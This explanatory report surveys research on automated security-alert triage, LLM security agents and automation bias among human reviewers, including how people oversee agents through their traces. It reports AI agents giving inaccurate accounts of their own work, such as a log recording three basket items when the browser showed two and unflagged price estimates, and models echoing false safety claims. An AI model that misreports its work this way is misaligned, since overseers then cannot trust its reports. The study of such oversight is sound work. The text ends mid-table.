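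Better rules can remove false alarms, but recognizing a benign trigger requires information about the organization that alerts usually lack. A filter that uses only the alert will therefore have difficulty identifying benign triggers.

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured how common each kind is. They obtained 115 million network alerts from the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, and classified the 14.4 million from December 2020 to July 2022:

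| Reason for the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Attack that succeeded** | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| **Attack that failed** | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| **Benign trigger** | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| **Unknown** | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The benign triggers included 2.7 million alerts set off by security firms that the center had hired to test its defences. Identifying them took a lot of manual work with two of the SOC's analysts, and a quarter of the alerts still had no clear explanation. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up and not documented.

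The 0.01% figure is less reliable than it seems because the 1,114 alerts came from only three attacks, one of which produced 1,101 of them. Without that attack, the share would be about one in a million. Estimates of how rare harm is can therefore differ greatly depending on whether they count alerts or attacks.

From 2020 the center automatically blocked the sources of some alerts, using rules that matched well-known attack patterns. This handled 45% of the alerts and left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. Reading those at one minute each would take 229 hours a day.

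In the attack with 1,101 alerts, the intruder got in at 3:42 a.m., the first alert came two minutes later, and an analyst recognized the attack at 7:11. Of 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, four raised no relevant network alert, so better triage could not have caught them. The SOC heard about those four from users or other sources.

### Closing alerts by learning from analysts

Most research on automated triage comes from outside working SOCs. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 core studies and found that only a small subset had evidence from production or field use.

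One of the more informative field reports comes from the security company Sophos, which monitors other organizations' networks. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, describe a system that predicts what an analyst would do with each alert:

1. AACT assigns the alert to a category, based on the rule that raised it or on its title.
2. It calculates how often analysts investigated alerts in that category over the past day, week and month, both for this customer and for all customers. It does the same for the accounts and computers that the alert names.
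3. It adds other information, such as how long ago this kind of alert last appeared on the customer's network.
4. A trained model turns all this into a probability that an analyst would open an investigation. If the probability is below a set threshold, AACT closes the alert. Otherwise the alert joins the analysts' queue, ranked by its score.

Analysts' decisions update these figures within five minutes. If an analyst has just confirmed an attack on an account, the next alert about that account gets a higher score.

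Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a miss rate of 1.36%. Sophos estimated the miss rate by sending analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would otherwise have closed. All but two of the missed alerts came from incidents that had also raised alerts AACT kept open, so the team missed far fewer incidents than alerts.

A low miss rate can still mean many wrongly closed alerts. In the historical data, analysts investigated about 13% of alerts. If the live stream was similar, a 1.36% miss rate would mean roughly 5,700 wrongly closed alerts in six months. Turcotte and her co-authors put the number at less than one per customer per week.

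The more serious limitation is that AACT learns from analysts' decisions, including their mistakes. Both missed incidents happened because analysts had mislabelled earlier alerts. If analysts routinely mistake a certain kind of attack for normal activity, AACT will learn to close those alerts. The analysts who check the sample will probably agree, so the measured miss rate would stay low. The paper proposes giving more weight to labels from experienced analysts, or to categories where several analysts agree. Two of its authors work at Sophos, and nobody outside the company has checked the live results.

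### AI agents that look for evidence

AACT needs a long record of human decisions. An agent built on a language model can instead investigate each alert by searching the logs, as an analyst would. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network, 225 of which came from an attack. The agent received one alert at a time and chose what to search for.

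The researchers first tried five common ways of organizing an agent's reasoning. Even the best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and three habits help explain why:

- **Agents treated an empty search as reassurance.** With one method, they dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when their searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place.
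- **Self-review did more harm than good.** When one agent reconsidered its own verdicts, it corrected 16 mistakes and turned 79 correct verdicts into wrong ones.
- **Agents did not check more carefully before dismissing an alert.** A wrong dismissal is the costlier mistake, because no person sees the alert afterwards.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA to avoid these habits. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. A second challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. The system may dismiss an alert only if it has found evidence of a harmless cause or has searched thoroughly enough to justify closing it. AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It sent 18.4% of all alerts to a person, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other methods.

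The fall in misses probably came mostly from the first agent's more careful investigation rather than from the debate between agents. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first agent working alone caught exactly as many attacks as the full system. In the main test, the third agent overruled the first 31 times, each time correctly dismissing a harmless alert that the first agent had wanted to escalate. The extra agents therefore reduced false alarms, but they raised the computing cost more than fivefold.

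It's also unclear how well AIDA would catch the attacks that matter most. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from scanning a website for hidden folders or known weaknesses, and NCSA's router already blocks much scanning automatically. AIDA missed four of the other five, including one of the two alerts for an attacker gaining higher privileges. Five alerts are too few to estimate reliably how often AIDA misses these rarer steps, and the overall miss rate of 3.1% is almost no help because nearly all the alerts came from scanning. In a second scenario with more varied attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts.

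Other tests have gone badly. In a simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model closed about 90% of false alarms, but it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that showed part of an attack. As a result, 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that detectors had caught had no alert left in the queue. Other alerts from the same incident often failed to make up for a miss, whereas at Sophos they nearly always did.

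Sorting can also fail. *CT0* (2026) tested a model that ranked groups of alerts for a team with time to review only a quarter of them. The model put 6.0% of the attack-related groups in that quarter, compared with 42.4% for a simple count and about 25% expected from random selection. The model had little information besides the type of alert and rough counts, which again suggests that the alert alone is often not enough.

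### Two ways to count wrong dismissals

Tsegai and colleagues also report that 99.3% of the alerts AIDA dismissed were benign. This sounds like another way of stating the 3.1% miss rate, but the two figures have different denominators:

| | Attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Escalated** | 218 | 12 | 230 |
| **Dismissed** | 7 | 1,010 | 1,017 |
| **Total** | 225 | 1,022 | 1,247 |

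The miss rate is the share of attack alerts that no person would see, here 7 of 225. The 99.3% is the share of dismissed alerts that were harmless, 1,010 of 1,017. When attacks are rare, this second figure is high even for a filter that misses many of them. Dismissing all 1,247 alerts unread would have been right 82% of the time. The best of the five earlier methods missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, yet 91.8% of its dismissals were correct. At NCSA, where about one alert in 10,000 came from a known successful attack, dismissing every alert unread would be right 99.99% of the time but would miss every attack.

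Buyers of triage software should therefore ask for the miss rate. The share of dismissals that are correct is more useful for deciding whether to recheck dismissed alerts. In this test, an analyst would have had to read about 145 dismissed alerts for each attack alert found.

If attacks were rarer, a smaller share of escalated alerts would also be real. In the test, 95% of escalated alerts came from the attack. If one alert in 10,000 came from an attack and AIDA's error rates stayed the same, only about one escalated alert in 120 would be real.

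### Microsoft's phishing trial

None of these tests measured how a filter's verdicts affect the analysts who work with it. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, measured this effect for an AI agent that Microsoft sells to judge emails employees have reported as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, and the trial took place before the product's general release.

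The trial recruited 167 professional security analysts from outside the company. Each sorted a queue of 25 real emails into malicious and harmless, with access to screenshots, links and attachments. Bono randomly assigned them to three groups:

- **Control (52 analysts)** saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- **Aware (56 analysts)** saw the emails that the agent judged malicious first. Each email came with the agent's verdict and a short explanation. These analysts also learned that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless verdicts were correct.
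- **Blind (59 analysts)** saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but without the verdicts or any mention of AI.

The emails came from a collection of 93, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono created mistakes to test the analysts by reversing its verdict on some emails and attaching an explanation that fitted each email's content. Every queue contained five threats, one of them mislabeled as harmless, and 20 harmless emails, one of them mislabeled as a threat. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and spotting a threat earned four times as many points as recognizing a harmless email.

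#### Where the gain came from

In Bono's main result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many threats per minute as the Control group. Bono calculated this gain from their results on the emails the agent flagged, although analysts in the trial reviewed all 25. The calculation assumes that, as in the product, the agent closes every email it judges harmless and analysts see only the rest.

About 83% of the gain came from hiding the mail judged harmless, and the other 17% from showing analysts the agent's verdicts and explanations. Most of the gain from hiding mail came from how few emails were malicious. Only 11 of the 93 were, so an analyst who sees just those 11 encounters 8.5 times as many threats per email, and any filter that made no mistakes would give the same result. With 20% of emails malicious and a less accurate agent (80% recall and 80% precision), the gain fell to 3.1 times.

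#### What happened when the agent was wrong

Seeing the verdict had very different effects on cleared mail and flagged mail:

| Agent's verdict | Analyst's mistake | Aware | Control |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| **Wrongly cleared a threat** | Missed the threat | 46% | 17% |
| **Correctly cleared harmless mail** | Called it malicious | 14% | 35% |
| **Wrongly accused harmless mail** | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
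| **Correctly flagged a threat** | Missed the threat | 12% | 18% |

Analysts who saw the agent clear a threat were nearly three times as likely to miss it as those in the Control group. In the Aware group, 26 of 56 people missed the threat, compared with nine of 52 in the Control group, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. The Aware group was not significantly more likely to accept a false accusation, so the results show automation bias in errors of omission but give no clear evidence of it in errors of commission.

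The evidence on false accusations is weak, though. Each analyst saw only one, and the six-point difference is compatible with anything from a 13-point improvement to a 25-point decline, so the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. About half of the Control group, which had no agent to mislead it, also called these emails malicious.

On cleared mail, the verdicts seem to have changed the analysts' threshold for calling an email malicious more than their ability to tell malicious emails from safe ones. The rates in the table give a sensitivity of about 1.3 for the Control group and 1.2 for the Aware group. But the Aware group needed much stronger evidence before calling a cleared email malicious, so they avoided many false alarms but also missed many threats. Some of this shift is reasonable for people who have just learned that 95% of these verdicts are correct.

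The order of the emails may also have contributed. An Aware analyst saw four threats among the first five emails and then only one among the next 20, while the Control group's threats were spread through the queue. After a long run of harmless mail, people might have missed the last threat even without a verdict. The Blind group's accuracy could have settled this, because that group saw the emails in the same order without verdicts. Bono uses the group's results to divide up the productivity gain but does not report its accuracy.

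#### Should anyone read cleared mail?

Bono concludes that analysts don't need to review mail the agent judges harmless. They tend to agree with the agent about it, so reviewing it takes time and adds little protection.

This argument relies on results from analysts who had already seen the agent's verdict. Control analysts, who hadn't seen it, caught 83% of the same planted misses. Human review therefore added little partly because of how the trial presented the mail. Even the Aware group caught 54% of these threats, and analysts would catch none if the mail were hidden from them.

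The effect on overall recall is also less reassuring than Bono suggests. With an agent that catches 80% of threats, close to Microsoft's measurements on large samples, hiding cleared mail lowered recall from 0.79 to 0.70. After adjustment for the analysts' experience, the fall was four percentage points and not statistically significant (p = 0.497). Bono concludes that the productivity gains do not reduce protection. But judging from the p-value, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about eight. The trial was meant to test whether recall stayed within a narrow band, such as three points either way, and it was too small to show that.

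The 0.70 is the agent's recall (0.80) multiplied by the share of flagged threats that analysts confirmed (0.88). For this arrangement to match the Control group's 0.79, the agent would need a recall of about 0.79/0.88, or 90%. Using the adjusted figures, it would need closer to 85%. Microsoft's agent caught all 11 threats in the trial, which would raise overall recall to 0.88, but an agent that catches only 76% of threats would catch all 11 about one time in 20.

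The trial's rates can be used to estimate what reading cleared mail would bring. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 118 of them malicious, and the agent catches 80% of the threats and is right about 80% of the emails it accuses:

| Who reads the cleared mail | Threats caught | Harmless emails called malicious | Hours spent on cleared mail |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Nobody** | 83 | 13 | 0 |
| **Analysts who see the verdict** | 96 | 133 | 26 |
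| **Analysts who don't see the verdict** | 103 | 313 | 35 |

The hours are based on analysts spending about two minutes on each harmless email. Bono's table gives the times in seconds, but the unit is probably minutes, because two seconds is too short to open and inspect an email's files.

If analysts read the cleared mail without seeing the agent's verdicts, they would catch the most threats, but nobody has tested this arrangement, and the estimate of 103 threats caught is probably too high. The planted misses were emails that the agent had recognized as malicious, and its real misses are likely to be harder for both people and the agent to spot. Only about one cleared email in 37 would be a threat, and people miss more threats when threats are rare. Analysts would also wrongly flag about 300 harmless emails.

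An analyst needs roughly four minutes to find a threat in the flagged mail and about two hours to find one in the cleared mail. A SOC that can't keep up with its flagged mail should not spend those two hours on cleared mail, but they may be worth spending at an organization where one successful phishing email could cost millions. Either way, hiding the cleared mail means accepting the agent's misses, and a sample of 11 malicious emails is weak evidence that those misses are too few to matter.

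### Output that analysts can check

An automated system can also prepare an alert for the analyst without deciding where it goes. Banstola, Irving and colleagues built an AI assistant called the Companion during 14 months of fieldwork in a university SOC, where two doctoral researchers worked as analysts (*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, 2026). The Companion searches the SOC's logs and outside databases for evidence about an alert and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It can't close alerts or change anything on the network, and an analyst decides every case.

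Experienced analysts got access to the Companion in late April 2026 but ran only three alerts through it in the first four weeks. Its reports described its search results accurately in text, but the analysts weren't willing to rely on these descriptions. One insisted on repeating the searches by hand, which defeated the purpose. The researchers then made the Companion attach a screenshot of each page it had consulted, as analysts do in their own reports. Analysts used it on 105 alerts over the next nine weeks, and on nearly half of the SOC's alerts in the last four weeks of the recorded period.

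Screenshots help analysts confirm a result at a glance because a separate tool captures them from the original source, while the language model writes the text and can make things up. Other changes may also have helped, such as letting analysts rewrite the Companion's instructions to suit their habits. Analysts reused more of its text when they had rewritten them.

A genuine screenshot doesn't prove the conclusion is right. In one case, the alert's background notes mentioned a known piece of malware as an example. The Companion looked the malware up in a public database and reported it as though it were on the computer in question. The database entry was real, but nothing connected the malware to that computer.

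The analysts reused at least some of the Companion's text in 91% of the 108 cases but kept its verdict in only 67%. Many of the disagreements concerned benign triggers. The Companion called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. In 15 of the 26, someone on campus had set up a certain kind of network tunnel. The analysts knew that students often do this, but the Companion had no way to look it up.

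The Companion seems to have saved the three analysts who used it most between 30% and 50% of the time they spent on an alert. This figure relies on their own estimates of how long the work took before. One said the time saved on routine steps went into analysing alerts in more depth. The other three analysts used the Companion for only eight alerts between them. All six had at least six months' experience, so the results may not apply to beginners who are still learning to judge alerts.

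Banstola and colleagues take the analysts' corrections as a sign that the analysts did not overtrust the Companion. But nearly all the corrections went in one direction. Analysts softened eight of its 30 malicious verdicts, while the reported totals imply that they accepted all 38 of its harmless ones. Similarly, people in Microsoft's trial questioned the agent's malicious verdicts more readily than its harmless ones. The Companion may have been right all 38 times, but nobody independently checked those alerts.

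## How seeing a machine's verdict first changes a reviewer's judgment

In Microsoft's phishing trial, the agent set the order of the emails and attached a verdict to each one before analysts in the Aware group looked at it. People call both steps "machine first", but a designer can use either without the other.

### Choosing the case and showing the verdict

| | Reviewer sees the verdict first | Reviewer forms a view first |
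|---|---|---|
| **Software chooses the cases** | A flagged alert arrives labelled "malicious" | A flagged alert arrives with no label |
| **Software doesn't choose the cases** | Every scan comes with an AI rating | An AI rating appears after the reader's answer |

A filter can select cases for further review without showing reviewers its verdict first. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial called ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the case went to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than ordinary double reading, in which two radiologists read each scan.

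The verdict can't be completely hidden from a reviewer whose queue contains only flagged events, because the reviewer knows that the filter flagged all of them. Knowing this gives little away when most flags are false. In the earlier example of 10,000 events, only one flagged event in 12 was harmful, so the reviewer still had nearly all the judging to do, whereas a label such as "data theft, 97% confident" leaves the reviewer much less to judge.

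### Following the machine into its mistakes

The classic experiment on automation bias is *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Students watched gauges in a simple flight simulator and responded when something needed attention. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended responses. The gauges were always right, and the aid was usually right.

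Students who had the aid made more errors of omission. When it failed to announce an event, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. They also made errors of commission, following its wrong recommendations about 65% of the time even though the gauges in front of them contradicted the aid.

Trained specialists make the same kind of mistake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

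| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Inexperienced** | 80% | 20% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81% | 25% |
| **Very experienced** | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms that the AI had rated wrongly wrong themselves. It is less clear how many of these errors the AI caused. As Diagnostic Imaging points out, the study had no comparison with radiologists who read without AI, and some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate anyway.

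In a later mammography experiment, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers also fixed their gaze on these cases less often and for less time, which may help explain the drop. If a reassuring verdict makes people look less, asking them to think harder about their final answer may not help much, because they will still lack the evidence they didn't collect.

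### Answering before seeing the verdict

An obvious remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other eight gave a provisional answer before seeing it and could then revise.

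The AI gave each finding a confidence score and marked it with a red triangle if the score was 60% or higher. This made it possible to compare findings that looked almost the same to the AI but fell on either side of the line:

| AI's confidence in the finding | Radiologists who saw the AI first | Radiologists who answered first |
|---|---:|---:|
| **55–59% (no triangle)** | 20% reported it | 25% reported it |
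| **60–65% (triangle)** | 48% reported it | 40% reported it |

The triangle had a larger effect on reviewers who saw it from the start. They also agreed with the AI slightly more often overall than those who answered first (91% of findings against 89%), whether the AI was right or wrong. On findings where experts seldom disagree, reviewers who saw the triangle from the start were right 96% of the time when the AI was right and 62% when it was wrong, compared with 94% and 66% for those who answered first.

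A visible flag made radiologists more likely to report a finding, while the absence of a flag made almost no difference. In the phishing trial, by contrast, the agent's reassuring verdicts misled people most. The effect on radiologists was also close to zero for findings that need urgent treatment, perhaps because they examined those more carefully regardless of the AI's verdict.

#### What it costs radiologists

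Fogliato and colleagues did not find that reviewers took longer when they answered before seeing the machine's verdict. Both groups averaged a little over three minutes an image, but individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a modest difference.

The cost came in good advice that the radiologists ignored. Those who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's. A rough calculation suggests that they should have changed many more. Their final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of findings, and the AI was right on 94% of findings while they were right on 90%. Because each answer is a yes or a no, exactly one side is right whenever they disagree, so

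AI right, radiologist wrong = (11 + 4)/2 = 7.5% of findings

radiologist right, AI wrong = (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5% of findings

The AI was therefore right in about two thirds of the remaining disagreements, meaning that it matched at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists. The panel members often disagreed among themselves, so some of the ignored advice may have been worse than it looks. The two groups were almost equally accurate overall (91% and 90%) because each group's gains in one area offset its losses in another.

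Radiologists who answered first also liked the tool less. They called it useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, and were more likely to feel that it slowed them down. They seemed less likely to treat disagreement with the AI as a warning. When they saw an urgent finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 9% of the time, compared with 22% for those who had seen the AI's answer from the start. With so few participants, those last two figures are very uncertain.

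#### What it costs everyone else

Experts with nine years' experience may be unusually reluctant to change their minds. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran a larger experiment with 199 paid online workers, who looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI offered suggestions and was wrong about the main ingredient a quarter of the time.

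Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. They had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the results below combine them. The last row is calculated from the first two and the AI's error rate, and does not appear in the paper.

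| Share who found the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **When the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **On all questions** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **When the AI was right (calculated)** | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Making people think first more than tripled their success when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Those who had to answer first were presumably about as accurate at first as the people without AI, so many must have given up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion. The radiologists had the opposite problem.

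Overall accuracy barely moved, because the thinking designs seem to have cost about five points when the AI was right. If those figures held for other error rates, making people think first would improve overall accuracy only when

share of wrong suggestions > 5/(5 + 19) ≈ 21%

The five-point loss is small enough that chance may explain part of it, so the 21% is only a rough guide. But it explains why a team with a very accurate filter might gain nothing, or even lose a little accuracy, by making reviewers answer first. Overall accuracy is also the wrong target if a missed attack does a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm. In that case, it can be worth having reviewers do slightly worse when the filter is right so that they catch more of its rare, harmful mistakes.

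People found the thinking designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do worst with the interfaces they liked and trusted most. A company that chooses a review screen by staff preference could therefore pick the one that protects it least. The thinking designs gave the most help to people who enjoy mental effort, who are probably not the reviewers a safety team needs to worry about.

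If reviewers answer before seeing the machine's verdict, the organization has a record of their independent judgment and can send any disagreements with the machine to a second person. This is useful even if no reviewer changes their mind after seeing the verdict.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The best evidence for letting software choose comes from MASAI, a randomized trial of AI-supported breast screening with more than 100,000 women in southwest Sweden. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram there. In the AI group, the steps were different:

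1. An AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of mammograms received each score.
2. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those scoring 10.
3. The radiologists knew the score from the beginning. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the instructions were to switch these marks on only after a first look at the images.
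4. For the 1% of mammograms with the highest risk, the instructions were to recall the woman for more tests unless the AI had made an obvious mistake.

The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are cancers doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

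| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Women screened** | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| **Readings by radiologists** | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| **Cancers found at screening** | 338 | 262 |
| **Women recalled who did not have cancer** | 772 | 765 |
| **Interval cancers per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Few other studies of machine-first review provide evidence this strong. This one measured harm to real patients, had a proper control group, and followed people long enough to find many of the cancers that both the AI and the radiologists had missed.

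The saving was possible because cancers are concentrated at the top of the scale. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite earlier studies in which 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If that also held in the trial, screening found a cancer in roughly one in 18 mammograms with a score of 10 and about one in 1,200 of the rest, so a second reader has far more to find in the first group.

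#### How far the result reaches

The interval-cancer result is good but less striking than the number of cancers found. The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise the interval-cancer rate by more than 20%, and it showed this. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but the rates correspond to only about 11 fewer interval cancers afterwards, with about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden until the next screening, so finding them early may have helped, while some might never have caused trouble. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, with no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive kind that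 is least likely to be dangerous. That is encouraging, but we can't tell from it how many of these women benefited.

For overseers of other systems, it matters more that the AI never cleared a patient on its own. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores. MASAI therefore supports using software to decide which cases get extra human attention. It is much weaker support for letting software close cases that no person has seen, as some SOCs do.

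The trial also can't show which part of the arrangement led radiologists to find more cancers. The AI chose which mammograms got a second reader, showed radiologists a score, and marked suspicious areas. The additional detections could have come from the score, the marks, the instruction to recall the highest-risk women, or some combination. Radiologists who saw a low score may well have looked less carefully, as in the experiments on automation bias, but if so, the other effects outweighed this. Looking once before seeing the marks may have helped radiologists stay careful, but nobody in the trial used the AI without this step.

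The other large screening studies tested different uses of AI. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with AI found about as many cancers as the usual two radiologists. In a Korean study where one radiologist read each mammogram, radiologists found 14% more cancers with AI support. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, calculates an average across the three studies but advises readers not to use that average.

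### Reading an agent's account of its own work

A person reviewing an AI agent's work usually starts with the agent's trace, its own record of what it did, why, and what it concluded. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people find mistakes in traces. They ran three studies using the Magentic-UI system, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

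In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. Together, the participant and the agent made errors in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the child price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In the incorrect pizza order, the log recorded three items added to the basket, and the participant believed it although the browser showed only two.

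Participants complained that the traces were long and repetitive, so the second study tested three kinds of summary. People recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. The tasks differed between designs, so easier questions may explain some of the gap. A flowchart shows little except the process, and people who accepted a wrong answer most often explained that the process had looked reasonable.

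The third study built the checklist into the full trace, with links from each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged some answers with this version and others with the ordinary trace:

| | Ordinary trace | With checklist and links |
|---|---:|---:|
| **All answers judged correctly** | 73% | 77% |
| **Average time when they caught an error** | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
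| **Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (out of 7)** | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published figures imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each version, so the new version did not help them catch more errors. The whole four-point gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had wrongly rejected with the ordinary trace. People found errors faster with the new version, but they were also more confident when they missed one.

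The green ticks may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers added them by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a tick. Such a tick is a machine verdict, as a risk score is, and the reviewer sees it before checking anything. A participant in the second study described the broader problem: "We can only validate by the path they go through." If the agent never opened the right web page, nothing in the trace will lead a reviewer to it.

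With 12 people in each study, these differences are imprecise. The studies had no group that worked out the answer before reading the trace, so they can't separate how much the agent's account misled people from how hard the tasks were. But they suggest that a tidier summary is a poor substitute for looking at the result itself. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding, that code reviewers with AI help reported more minor defects but no additional serious ones.

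### When the reviewer is another AI model

Many organizations now run one automated check after another, and the second often receives the first one's findings. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether AI models that look for security flaws in code are better than people at detecting an earlier tool's errors.

They used pairs of real functions (short pieces of a program), one with a security flaw and the other with the flaw fixed. A static analyser, which examines code without running it, produced notes on each function. The researchers then falsified some of the notes in one of two ways:

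- **A false assurance** stated that a safety check existed in the flawed code, often citing a line number, when there was no such check.
- **A false alarm** stated that the repaired code lacked a check that it actually had.

A model could refute either kind of false note by reading the function. The study compared these notes with accurate ones about the same operations, so any difference came from the notes being false. It covered 11 model versions from four Chinese companies and more than 16,000 audits.

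False assurances made some models miss more flaws. One model, deepseek-chat, found 75% of the flaws with accurate notes and 64% with false assurances, and four of seven models in a later replication lost between 13 and 19 points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 models, and sometimes improved it. A model would look for a check it was told was missing, find it and correctly conclude that the code was safe, but it often just repeated a claim that the check was there. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

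This resembles what the analysts in Microsoft's trial did, but the explanation is easier to test in a model. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It could catch most of the false assurances, but usually didn't check them unless asked.

Not every model showed this pattern. One disputed false assurances more often than false alarms, and another called so much code unsafe that neither kind of note changed its judgments. None of the models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and the seven in the replication ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the strongest current systems may behave differently.

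#### Chains of checks

Suppose a first tool wrongly describes 10% of flaws as safe, and a second model then reviews everything. A team that tested the second model with accurate notes would measure a miss rate of 25%, and might expect the chain to miss

10% × 25% = 2.5% of flaws

But the second model matters most when the first tool is wrong, and then it misses 36%:

10% × 36% = 3.6% of flaws

The chain lets through almost 50% more flaws than the team expected. Attackers have an even better chance of getting flaws through, because they can target the first tool's blind spots and let its assurance mislead the second.

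Telling the second model to be careful did not reliably help. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised detection by 18 points in the first test, but on new code the gain was only seven points and could have been chance. Having the model give a verdict before it read the notes, which the human studies also tried, raised detection under false assurances by only about five points. Deleting the assurances didn't help, possibly because a list of operations without warnings was reassuring enough.

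Checking the claims in a separate step worked best. One call to the model checked every claim against the code, and a second call carried out the review with the refuted claims clearly labelled. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were accurate. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which could be chance. The method doubles the number of calls.

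It may be simpler not to pass the notes on. Liu and Gao tested two models with and without the analyser's full, accurate notes, and the notes improved accuracy by only about two points, again within the range of chance. A second model that reads only the code would lose very little accuracy, and it could not inherit the first tool's mistakes. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier in Claude Code for similar reasons.

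## Acting before a person can look: limits, holds and later review

A reviewer can judge a case correctly but too late to prevent the damage. Software may therefore need to act first, even when a person would judge the case better.

### Time to harm and time to judge

The time to harm runs from the start of an event until its damage becomes serious. The time to judge includes both the wait before anyone looks and the review that follows, and the wait is often much longer than the review. An analyst recognized the largest attack in the NCSA data nearly three and a half hours after the first alert.

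Waiting also has a cost, which varies with the event. Holding a code change overnight may cost a team a few hours, while holding a card payment for ten minutes loses the sale. Together with whether anyone can undo the damage, these times give four ways to handle an event:

| | A person can decide in time | A person can't decide in time |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone can undo the damage** | Run it and review it later | Stop it automatically and let a person restore it |
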